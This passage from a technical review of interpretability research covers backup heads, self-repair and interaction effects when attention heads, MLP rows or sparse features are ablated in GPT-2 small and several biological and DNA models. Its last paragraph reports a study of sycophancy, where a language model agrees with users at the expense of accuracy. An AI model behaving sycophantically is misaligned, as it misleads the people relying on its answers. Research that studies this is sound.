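| Size of effect | Present | 0.603 |
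| Best gradient-based score | Present | 0.665 |
| Size of effect | Removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Activity correlated with that of the name movers | Present | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Present | 0.96 |

Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers is less useful for finding backup heads than comparing its effect before and after, because many heads are important in both states. The comparison also works with other measures of importance: the before-and-after difference in the best gradient-based score gives an AUC of 0.938. A version of conditional co-ablation that adds up only the pair interactions with the three name movers reaches 0.927, so the higher-order terms add little here. This version needs 567 runs over the test sentences, compared with 283 for the full method.

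The last two rows show that these backups can be detected in the intact model. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only measurements of a head's own activation, sensitivity and single-removal effect. Real backups are active on the same sentences as the name movers, and they attend to the right name. Ranking heads by either property still requires knowledge of the circuit or the task.

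Although the AUC is 0.941, only four of the eight backup heads rank in the top eight, and six rank in the top 20. Ranking by the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference puts all eight in the top 20 and raises the AUC to 0.984. Gong and colleagues keep the difference because it fits their mathematical identity and avoids dividing by effects close to zero.

The comparison is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had also chosen the eight backups by measuring heads after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to make a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little directly. Three of them are among the original eight. On this list, conditional co-ablation has an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for the size of the effect in the intact model.

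Exposing the backup heads depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the model. Gong and colleagues tested 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, size of effect on the output, and depth. Conditioning on these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is below chance.

Normalization doesn't explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues fixed every normalization factor at its value in the intact model, the backups retained about 80% of their growth. The growth of other heads became negative on average, and the AUC rose to 0.983. Although normalization contributes to self-repair in general, here it mostly obscured the difference between backups and other heads.

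### Do the backups respond to the loss?

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response to losing the name movers preserves the model's performance, which a ranking doesn't show. Removing the backups as well wouldn't isolate that response, because it would also remove what they contributed all along. The team therefore removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run, so the backups kept their usual contribution but couldn't respond to the loss. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so their response was protecting performance.

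Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37. A large drop does not prove that the frozen heads are backups. The eight heads chosen by the best gradient-based score included none of the known backups, yet freezing them lowered it by 1.36. One likely reason is that freezing also affects heads that suppress the right name. Such a head, frozen at its intact output, keeps lowering the right name's score even after the name movers have stopped raising it.

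The evidence suggests that backup heads become more important gradually as the name movers weaken, rather than switching on when they fail. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs to zero in four equal steps and measured the extra damage from removing one backup. The damage averaged 0.047 at the start, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 after successive steps. These increases are almost equal, whereas a switch would produce little change at first and then a jump.

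This fits the argument by Ahmad and colleagues that self-repair comes from a connection already at work in the intact model. They varied the strength of an earlier signal and measured how much later heads contributed. In this circuit, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that the signal could reach increased linearly as the signal weakened. However, if the heads switched abruptly at a different signal strength for each sentence, the average over many sentences might still rise smoothly.

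Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they found make the circuit more complete. They removed the name movers and compared how much the logit difference fell in the full model and in the circuit alone. For a circuit without backups, the two falls differed by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. Adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the name movers were removed reduced it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. A circuit can therefore match the model's overall response without containing the right heads.

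In a stricter test, they removed the name movers together with the top eight heads, and compared the logit difference on each sentence with the one they got by removing the name movers and the known backups. The two differed by 0.99 on average. With random heads in place of the top eight, the gap was 1.24, so the match is only modestly better than chance.

### Other circuits and models

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads from GPT-2 small, using three kinds of prompt for each. They then froze the remaining heads one at a time to measure how much each made up for the removed heads. The ranking by conditional co-ablation agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The correlation was about 0.2 for name movers and for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and close to zero for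 heads that detect duplicate tokens.

The researchers also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads, plus ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the ten chosen by conditional co-ablation brought the total damage to between 1.9 and 22 times the damage with ten random heads. This ratio averaged 6.7 over model families, compared with 6.9 for the best gradient-based score, which uses only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation did better in five of the eight models, so neither method has a clear advantage.

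This test measures the total damage from removing all 14 heads, so it can't distinguish backups, which become important only after the first four heads are removed, from heads that were already important in the intact model. Gong and colleagues couldn't repeat the more direct test they had used in GPT-2 small because there is no agreed list of backups for these models.

Conditional co-ablation also needs a known set of heads to remove first, and it doesn't provide a way to find one. The set can be incomplete. With just one of the three name movers, the AUC in GPT-2 small was still 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

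## Interactions hidden inside single-head results

Experimenters usually look for an interaction by removing two units together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the damage from patching a single attention head already includes an interaction between that head and the rest of the network. In GPT-2 small, this interaction hides most of the effect of the strongest name mover. Their results for pairs also suggest that three of the best-known backup heads hardly respond to the loss of the name movers, which seems to conflict with the high score of conditional co-ablation.

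### Four runs for one head

The calculation uses two prompts. The original prompt is a sentence from the name-completion task, such as the one about Mary and John. The altered prompt follows the same template with three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice. The experimenter runs the network on each prompt, then repeats both runs with one head's output taken from the other prompt, and measures the logit difference in all four runs.

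| Run | Prompt | Head's output comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original |
| 2 | Original | Altered |
| 3 | Altered | Original |
| 4 | Altered | Altered |

Run 1 minus run 2 is the damage from patching the head, which is the usual single-head result. Run 3 minus run 4 is the *pure indirect effect*, the amount by which the head's original output raises the logit difference when the network otherwise runs on the altered prompt. Both comparisons make the same change to the head, but against different backgrounds. The interaction term, INT, is the difference between them:

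INT = (run 1 − run 2) − (run 3 − run 4)

damage = pure indirect effect + INT

Statisticians call the damage the natural indirect effect, although the computer scientist Judea Pearl first used that name for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

The strongest name mover is L9H9, which is head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero. Averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, its figures are

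0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281

On the altered prompt, restoring this one head raises the logit difference by 2.575. On the original prompt, patching it lowers the difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the network keeps Mary's logit higher without it.

INT has the opposite sign to the interaction I(A,B) because INT is the change in the head's effect when the rest of the network goes from the altered prompt to the original, and I(A,B) is the change in the other direction. If the output is max(a, b), where a is the head and b is the rest, the four runs give 1, 1, 1 and 0. The damage is then 0 and the pure indirect effect is 1, so INT is −1, while I(A,B) is +1. With min(a, b), the runs give 1, 0, 0 and 0, and both signs reverse. The INT of −2.281 for L9H9 therefore means that the head and the rest of the network are super-additive, as they would be if each could partly substitute for the other.

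### Why a head interacts with the rest of the network

If all the information in a layer had to pass through one head, the head would have nothing to interact with. But the head's output is only one term in a sum, and the other terms bypass it. Call this bypass r and the head's output h on the original prompt, and r′ and h′ on the altered one. If Ψ is the function by which the later layers turn the sum into a logit difference, then

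damage = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′)

pure indirect effect = Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′)

Both lines measure the effect of moving from h′ to h, but from different starting points. They differ if Ψ is steeper at one point than at the other.

Suppose that Ψ(z) = 10z + z², that r′ and h′ are 0, and that r is 3 and h is 2. The damage is Ψ(5) − Ψ(3) = 75 − 39 = 36, the pure indirect effect is Ψ(2) − Ψ(0) = 24, and INT is 12. Halving r and h reduces the damage to 14, the pure indirect effect to 11, and INT to 3. INT falls to a quarter of its original size, while the damage falls only to about two fifths. Without the z² term, INT would be zero however large the changes were.

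Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version. Let δₕ = h − h′ and δᵣ = r − r′ be the changes in the head and the bypass. Then

INT = δₕᵀ H̄ δᵣ

|INT| ≤ ‖δₕ‖ × ‖δᵣ‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ)

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the sums in the four runs. In the example, H̄ is the single number 2, so INT is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. INT is zero if the head or the bypass doesn't change between prompts, or if their effects on the output add. These effects always add when the later layers are affine, meaning that their output is a constant plus fixed multiples of their inputs.

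The inequality gives only an upper limit, so two very different prompts can still produce little interaction. It also requires Ψ to be smooth, which is true of GPT-2 small but not of a network whose neurons cut off sharply at zero. To check the formula, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads from their original to their altered values. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the curvature stays about the same.

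### How the interaction changes rankings

Researchers often rank heads by how much damage ablating each one causes, and treat the top-ranked heads as the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared this ranking with a ranking by pure indirect effect. If INT were negligible, the two rankings would agree.

They agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.996, on a task where GPT-2 small must match a verb to a singular or plural noun and the two prompts differ by one word. The correlation was 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on Greater-Than, a task where the model completes a span of years with a later year. Because these tasks differ in more than the distance between prompts, the name task gives a cleaner comparison. There, the researchers varied only the altered prompt, and the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the two names and 0.509 when they used three unrelated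 names. In larger models, it fell as low as 0.15 on the name task (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 on Greater-Than (GPT-2 XL).

Heads with effects near zero change places easily, which may account for part of the disagreement. But important heads also move a long way among the 144 in GPT-2 small:

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | INT | Damage | Rank by pure effect | Rank by damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
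| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | Steers attention away from "John" | −0.021 | +1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | +1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H6's output favors the right name when the rest of the network runs on the altered prompt. But patching this head raises the logit difference by 0.473, so someone who looked only at the damage from patching would conclude that it harms the task.

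The pure indirect effect misses other heads. Nine heads in the circuit help detect the repeated name, and all nine rank in the top 26 by damage, but only L5H5 ranks that high by pure indirect effect. The altered prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads leaves the others in the chain without the information they depend on.

Using more similar prompts would reduce the interaction, but it wouldn't give a better list of heads. With the two names swapped, all four of the circuit's induction heads, including L5H5, would drop out of the top 26 by damage. The induction heads' outputs probably change little because a name still occurs twice in the swapped prompt. Effects also vary so much across prompts that, for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect is larger than the size of its mean.

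Networks built to test circuit-finding methods mostly lack these interactions. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small network structured like a language model, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such networks, and in 99 of them INT was effectively zero for every unit and pair of prompts. Tracr stores each variable of the program separately, and each step reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a unit and its bypass usually just add. A method could do well on these networks and still fail on trained ones, where units interact.

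It is less clear how much these interactions matter for choosing a circuit in practice. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) trained a method that scores heads in sets instead of one at a time. They tested it on fifteen combinations of model and task, measuring how much performance the network lost when they patched the top-ranked heads. With one configuration per model, the method averaged 0.65, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary ranking by single-head damage.

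### Pairs and larger groups

INT shows that a head interacts with the rest of the network, but not which part it interacts with. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched pairs of heads and calculated I(A,B).

Each of the four heads that steer attention away from "John" was tested with each of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name. All 36 pairs were sub-additive, meaning that patching both heads did less damage than the sum of patching each alone. The interactions ranged from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The largest interaction was between L8H6 and L5H5. Patching them separately does damage of 1.214 and 1.082, which adds up to 2.296, but patching both does only about 1.79. With L5H5 already patched, the damage from patching L8H6 falls from 1.21 to 0.71. One would expect this if the two heads form a chain in which L8H6 uses information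 from L5H5.

The same four heads were super-additive with both negative name movers, in all eight pairs. The sign reverses because here the four heads feed into heads that count against the right answer. For example, patching L8H6 halves the harm done by L10H7, from 1.25 to 0.62. A limit on how far the logit difference can fall might explain the sub-additive pairs, but not these super-additive ones.

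Interactions between large groups can be stronger still. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The smaller removal did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. Patching only the 118 heads outside the circuit cost 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups is

3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 ≈ −2.5

The outside heads therefore add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract about 1.08 when it is removed. This change from helpful to harmful makes the combined effect sub-additive, whereas a sub-additive result between two heads suggested a chain. So the damage from removing a circuit isn't a share of a fixed total.

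In the Greater-Than task, four of the six pairs among the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small were sub-additive, as expected from earlier research that described these MLPs mostly as a chain. The other two pairs, MLP 1 with MLP 2 and MLP 2 with MLP 3, were super-additive. Removing MLP 1 alone did damage of 0.374, removing MLP 2 alone did 0.517, and removing both did 1.107, for an interaction of +0.216. Replacing the MLPs' outputs with averages gave the same signs as replacing them with outputs from an altered prompt. No one had removed these MLPs in pairs before, so there is no independent account of their roles to compare with the result.

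### Which heads are backups?

Wang and colleagues had labeled eight heads as backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether each one contributes more to the right answer once the name movers are gone. The table gives the damage from patching each head before and after patching all three name movers, starting with the four heads that most resemble name movers.

| Head | Damage, name movers intact | Interaction with name movers | Damage, name movers patched |
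|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | 0.113 | −0.015 | 0.098 |
| L10H1 | 0.110 | +0.017 | 0.127 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | +0.009 | −0.015 |
| L10H6 | 0.177 | +0.097 | 0.274 |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | +0.260 | 0.312 |
| L11H9 | 0.045 | +0.066 | 0.111 |
| L9H7 | 0.336 | +0.028 | 0.364 |
| L11H2 | −0.359 | +0.596 | 0.237 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers gain almost nothing when the name movers are removed. Their INT is negative, so something in the network makes them less necessary on the original prompt, but it doesn't seem to be the name movers. More than half of the total gain comes from L11H2, which lowers the right name's lead in the intact model and raises it after the name movers are removed.

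The negative name mover L10H7, which is not on the list of backups, responds even more strongly. Patching it normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. This is an interaction of about +1.5, compared with about +1.1 for all eight labeled backups added together. A head can therefore have a large positive interaction with the name movers without doing the same job.

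Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation ranked the eight labeled backups far above most other heads, with an AUC of 0.941. This seems to conflict with the results above, but their score covers changes to the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup's squared effect lies in the logit difference between the two names. A head can score highly because its effect on other words grows, even if its effect on the logit difference hardly changes.

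Their score also doesn't include the direction of an effect. L11H2 has the largest signed gain in the table, from −0.359 to +0.237, but the size of its effect falls. If the score were the square of the logit difference alone, it would drop from 0.129 to 0.056, and L11H2 would be rated less important after the name movers are removed.

The replacement value is a less likely explanation. Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from the altered prompt. When Gong and colleagues drew replacement outputs at random from their own sentences, the AUC was 0.961, and with average outputs it was 0.974. However, their random outputs could come from any token position, whereas the altered prompts differed from the originals only in the names. Gong and colleagues also reported only how well the ranking matched the labels under these replacements, not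 how each head's effect on the logit difference changed.

With an AUC of 0.941, about 8 of the 133 other heads rank above a labeled backup on average. A backup can rank that high with only a small gain, because most heads gain nothing when the name movers are removed. The labels may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads because their direct effects exceeded 2% after removing the name movers, a cut-off they called arbitrary. They didn't require those effects to have grown. If three of the labels are wrong, a method that perfectly identified heads with growing effects on the logit difference would get a lower AUC for leaving those three out.

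On the signed logit difference, the two studies agree about the labeled backups as a group. Once the name movers were gone, the average damage from removing one labeled backup roughly doubled in Gong and colleagues' experiment and rose from 0.06 to 0.19 in the table. Both studies also found that L10H6 became more important. Gong and colleagues report that its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21.

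The conflict is therefore mainly about individual heads. The evidence from Vaidyanathan and colleagues counts against calling L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 backups for the name movers, at least if a backup has to protect the right answer's lead. The AUC is consistent with this because it doesn't measure that lead. Settling the question would require measuring each head's signed effect on the same sentences with both replacement values.

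The backups as a group can also look more important than the heads they back up. In *Slaying the Hydra*, patching the labeled backups together caused damage of 0.74, compared with 0.14 for the name movers. Holding later heads at their original outputs during the patching, so that they couldn't respond, reversed the order, with damage of 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers. The later heads' responses had hidden about 1.0 of the name movers' effect. Those later heads include L10H7, so not all of this compensation comes from backups.

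### When either of two causes is enough

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these problems to the idea behind ablation that A causes B if B wouldn't have happened without A. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so by this test neither throw was a cause. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined. In a network, two neurons might each push a third close to its maximum, so that removing either one alone changes little.

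Philosophers distinguish this from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Mueller treats backup heads as preemption and argues that ablation would reveal the first cause, and that removing it would then reveal the second. But this works only if the backup is incomplete, because if Billy's rock would certainly have broken the bottle, removing Suzy's throw doesn't change the outcome either. The name movers in GPT-2 small come close to this case, since removing all three does little damage.

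Mueller argues that missing even a few causes is a problem because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so single ablations could consistently miss the same kinds. Testing every combination would avoid this but takes too many runs, so he recommends patching in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda had proposed. Chen and colleagues prove that patching units on the original prompt can't recover a complete OR gate, while restoring them on the altered prompt can't recover a complete AND gate. L9H9 and L8H6 are approximate examples, since each ranks first in one direction and much lower in the other. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, both directions together take 290 runs for each pair of prompts, far fewer than testing every pair of heads.

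Testing a unit in both directions can still miss its effect. Suppose the output is 1 if c is present, or if both a and b are. On the original prompt, removing a doesn't change the output because c is enough. On the altered prompt, restoring a doesn't change it because b is missing. The damage, the pure indirect effect and INT are all zero for a, and also for b. Only an experiment that changes several units together would reveal their effect.

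In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several active units were each enough to produce the same effect. He thought that units' contributions usually add, in which case ablating one unit at a time would find them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) partly supports this view. Yavuz gave three small language models questions that take two steps to answer, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. He replaced the outputs of 12 neurons with their outputs on a simpler question, whose answer was Simba, and tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

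Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, patching either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to do this. If an experimenter patched both groups and then undid one patch, the other would still produce the intermediate answer, so that answer is overdetermined.

The neurons' contributions were nevertheless mostly additive. Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction above Yavuz's threshold, and a scaled sum of the neurons' individual effects typically explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Either group could change the answer mainly because each one's total effect was large enough to overcome the original answer's lead, as in the threshold explanation for the digit classifier. Separate groups were also more common when that lead was small. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below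 4 and in 4 of the other 13, although Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing the results for one of the models.

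## Two biological models with opposite results for pairs

Two studies from 2026 removed units jointly from models trained on biological data and got opposite results. In a model of gene activity, removing two or three units together nearly always had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In a model of DNA, removing two units together did about 72 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The studies differ in what they removed, where the units were in the network, and how they measured the effects. The measure alone may explain the gene-activity result.

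### Sparse features in a single-cell model

Geneformer is an 18-layer network trained on records of gene activity in about 100 million single cells. It works much like a language model, with genes in place of words. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed groups of sparse features from it. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder describes the running list with 4,608 features and sets all but the 32 most active at each position to zero. Removing a feature means subtracting its contribution from the running list and leaving the rest unchanged. Kendiukhov then ran the remaining layers and measured how much each feature in the last layer changed.

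Each of the eight triplets in the experiment had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven triplets, all three features related to the same biological process, either vesicle transport, cell division or metabolism. The eighth combined DNA repair with cell division. Kendiukhov tested all seven ways of removing one, two or three features from each triplet, using 200 cells from a laboratory line of leukemia cells.

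Write e(A) for the standardized change in a last-layer feature when feature A is removed. The ratio for a triplet is

R = |e(A,B,C)| / (|e(A)| + |e(B)| + |e(C)|)

A ratio of 1 means the changes add, and a lower ratio means they are sub-additive. For an earlier set of 20 pairs, each from a single process, the median ratio was 0.74 and no pair was super-additive. The pairs within the eight triplets had similar average ratios, from 0.72 to 0.78. The triplets themselves had lower ratios, from 0.55 to 0.67, and the seven from a single process averaged 0.59. Among 5,000 combinations of a triplet and an affected feature, 94.1% were sub-additive, 5.8% were additive and seven were super-additive. Kendiukhov concluded that related features carry redundant copies of the same information, and that the redundancy increases as more of them are removed.

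### How additive changes can look sub-additive

The difficulty is in how the changes are standardized. An accompanying paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), explains the calculation for single features. For each cell, the calculation takes the difference in a later feature's activity between the ablated and the intact run. It then divides the mean difference by a standard deviation, a measure of spread. The paper calls this standard deviation "pooled", which usually refers to the spread of the activity itself, but the described procedure records only the spread of the differences.

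If that is the divisor, features that don't interact at all will look sub-additive. Suppose that removing A or B lowers a later feature's activity by these amounts in four cells:

| Cell | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Mean ÷ standard deviation | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |

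In every cell, the fall from removing both features exactly equals the sum of the falls from removing each one separately. But the ratio is 2.83 / (2 + 2) = 0.71, because removing both features also increases the spread.

More generally, suppose that each of n features causes a mean change m with standard deviation s, and that the changes add and vary independently from cell to cell. The joint mean is then n × m and the joint standard deviation is √n × s, so

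R = (n × m) / (√n × s) ÷ (n × m / s) = 1/√n

This gives 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triplets, compared with the reported 0.74 and 0.59. Features that act separately would therefore produce nearly the same ratios, including the drop from pairs to triplets that Kendiukhov interprets as deepening redundancy.

The same explanation would account for the lack of super-additive results. If the changes are independent, the joint mean would have to exceed the sum by more than 41% for a pair's ratio to pass 1, and by more than 73% for a triplet's. The ratio is even lower if the changes tend to be large in the same cells. If B caused the same falls as A in the example, the joint falls would be 2, 2, 6 and 6, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the ratio would be 0.5.

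If Kendiukhov instead divided by the spread of the activity itself, which may be about the same in every run, a ratio of 0.74 would be evidence of real sub-additivity. With a fixed divisor of 2, the effects in the table become 1, 1 and 2, and the ratio is 1. The case for redundancy depends on which standard deviation the calculation used. Reporting the signed mean changes without dividing them would avoid this ambiguity.

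A smaller problem is that ignoring the signs can make additive effects look sub-additive. If removing A lowers a feature by 3 and removing B raises it by 1, an additive joint effect is a fall of 2, and the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. This probably can't explain most of the results. In the single-feature experiments, about 80% of the significant changes were falls. At that rate, three independent changes would have the same sign about half the time, and they would do so a quarter of the time even if rises and falls were equally likely. Yet only about 6% of the triplet results were not sub-additive.

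The values 0.71 and 0.58 also arise when an experimenter measures changes in many features as the length of a single vector. If removing A changes one feature by 1 and removing B changes a different feature by 1, the joint change has length √2, while the separate lengths add up to 2, so the ratio is 0.71. Kendiukhov calculated the ratio for each later feature separately, so this effect doesn't apply here, but it does affect any study that compares the combined, unsigned size of changes in many features.

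Once two features of a triplet were gone, removing the third added very little, with medians between 0.006 and 0.184. This result is harder to attribute to the arithmetic, because if the effects were equal and independent, the third removal should still add about 0.32 times its separate effect. The lowest medians may reflect real sub-additivity, or the third feature may have had little effect on most of these later features to begin with.

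The experiment didn't test random features, so the mixed triplet is the closest it has to a control. If shared information caused the low ratios, features from different processes should have a ratio closer to 1. The mixed triplet's ratio was 0.56, slightly below the average for the others. This is weak evidence because DNA repair and cell division are closely related, but it fits the possibility that the ratio doesn't depend on which processes the features represent.

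Even real sub-additivity wouldn't show that the features can replace each other. The features in each triplet come from successive layers, so an earlier one can act through a later one. Kendiukhov had already traced such a chain, in which removing a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 strongly reduced another in layer 5, and removing the layer-5 feature reduced a cell-division feature in the last layer. Removing two features from such a chain does little more than removing one. Also, once a removal has pushed a feature out of the 32 most active, its activity is zero, and a second removal can't reduce it further.

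### Two weight rows in a DNA model

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, removed rows of weights. The last step of an MLP turns its neurons' outputs into a list of numbers and adds them to the running list. Each number comes from its own row of weights, so zeroing one row stops the MLP from changing one entry of the running list. They focused on "high-gain" rows, which produce unusually large numbers. For most models, they required a row's largest output to be at least five times the median for its layer.

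Tzanakakis and colleagues first removed one high-gain row from each of 22 language and DNA models. As controls, they removed five random rows from the same layer, one at a time, and then the five other rows that ranked highest on a measure of weight size. Removing the high-gain row increased the model's loss by more than removing the median random row did in 20 of the 22 models, and by more than removing the median large-weight row did in 19. The increase ranged from almost nothing to 699%. Removing single rows can't reveal interactions between rows, so they then examined a few models more closely.

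One of the two models was DNABERT-2, which was trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA. The test used 256 stretches of the human genome, each 600 bases long, with the same 15% of tokens (4,453) hidden in every run. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right token.

| Rows set to zero | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Layer 9, row 264 | 0.0218 |
| Layer 9, row 294 | 0.0064 |
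| Both | 2.0400 |

The interaction is 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = +2.0118. Removing either row alone lowers the typical value of the probability p by about 2% or less, while removing both lowers it by 87%. The two rows belong to the same MLP and operate in parallel, so neither can act through the other, whereas the Geneformer features could.

A second experiment supports the result. Tzanakakis and colleagues took ten high-gain rows, including these two, and measured the damage from removing 118 combinations of two or more. They fitted formulas to most of the combinations and used them to predict 20 that they had set aside. A formula that gave each row its own fixed contribution explained 58% of the variation in damage. Adding a term for each of the 45 pairs raised this to 79%. The formula with pair terms also had smaller errors in all 100 other splits of the data. Rows 264 and 294 had the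 largest pair term, although the data didn't include the test of removing just those two.

Tzanakakis and colleagues made no comparison with pairs of ordinary rows, so it isn't clear how unusual such an interaction is. They present it as proof that such pairs exist in one model and make no claim about how common they are.

### Halving the rows instead of removing them

When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved the two rows instead of setting them to zero, the interaction was still positive, but only +0.0528. By the formula of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, halving both changes would leave a quarter of the interaction, or about 0.50, if the curvature stayed the same. The measured value is roughly a tenth of that.

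DNABERT-2 therefore works well with half of each row, or with one row intact and the other removed, but fails when both are removed. Two units would behave this way if each could compensate for the loss of the other. The failure also means the figure of 2.0118 describes a network far from its normal operation. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation can cause this kind of breakdown. The rows were chosen for their large outputs, so zeroing both may remove a large constant that later layers depend on, as well as information about the DNA.

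Separate contributions could produce the same pattern if the model were very sure of its answers. The loss has no sharp cut-off, unlike accuracy, but it hardly changes while the right token has a large lead. Suppose that the right token's score is 10 above that of its only rival and that each row contributes 6 to this lead:

| Change to the two rows | Lead | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 4 | 0.018 |
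| Remove both | −2 | 2.127 |
| Halve one | 7 | 0.001 |
| Halve both | 4 | 0.018 |

The interaction is about +2.09 for full removal and +0.016 for halving, even though the contributions to the lead simply add. This explanation is unlikely here because DNA is hard to predict. GENERator, another DNA model in the study, had a loss of 6.4 when intact, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.2% for the right token. When the right token is this far behind, subtracting twice as much from its score raises the loss by about twice as much. Measuring DNABERT-2's scores in all four runs would show whether the explanation holds.

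### Three rows in one layer

The same study shows how much the interaction can vary within a single layer. In layer 7 of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, Tzanakakis and colleagues found that removing row 227 increased the loss by 698.9%, removing row 161 increased it by 287.2%, and removing row 749 increased it by only 2.2%. They then removed the rows in pairs:

| Rows removed | Sum of single increases | Joint increase | Interaction (percentage points) |
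|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 |
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 |

The last pair gives the strangest result. Removing row 161 alone ruins the model's performance, but removing row 749 as well restores it almost completely. A mistake in putting the weights back between runs could also produce this result, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated all the measurements with separately written code and got the same values.

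The interaction is strongly negative, but the two rows don't form a chain. They belong to the same MLP, and breaking a chain twice should do at least as much damage as breaking it once. They don't duplicate each other either, since removing one would then matter more once the other was gone. Row 749 may disrupt later layers unless row 161 offsets it. However, the two rows point in similar directions, and one might expect opposite weights if one row offset the other. Their cosine similarity of 0.395 is the highest among 19,900 pairs of rows in that layer. Tzanakakis and colleagues offer no mechanism.

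### What "redundant" means

Kendiukhov calls super-additive groups synergistic and sub-additive ones redundant, as the study of particle jets did. Meyes and colleagues instead took super-additive damage as the sign of redundancy. In the accompanying paper, Kendiukhov uses a different test of redundancy. Removing a feature usually reduced the activity of later ones, which he 

takes to mean that features mostly carry necessary rather than redundant information. Geneformer's features are therefore necessary by this test, although they are redundant by the test of additivity.

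In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) use "redundant" in much the same way as the triplet study. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to play three agreeable personas in 948 situations involving social pressure. One persona agreed out of warmth, another to win approval, and the third to avoid conflict. Of the 96 attention heads they examined, 26 mattered more for the warm persona than for the other two.

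Jain and colleagues describe two of these heads, L22H9 and L22H3, as synergistic because removing both disrupted the output substantially more than removing either alone. That comparison isn't enough to show a positive interaction, because removing both would also do more damage if their effects simply added.

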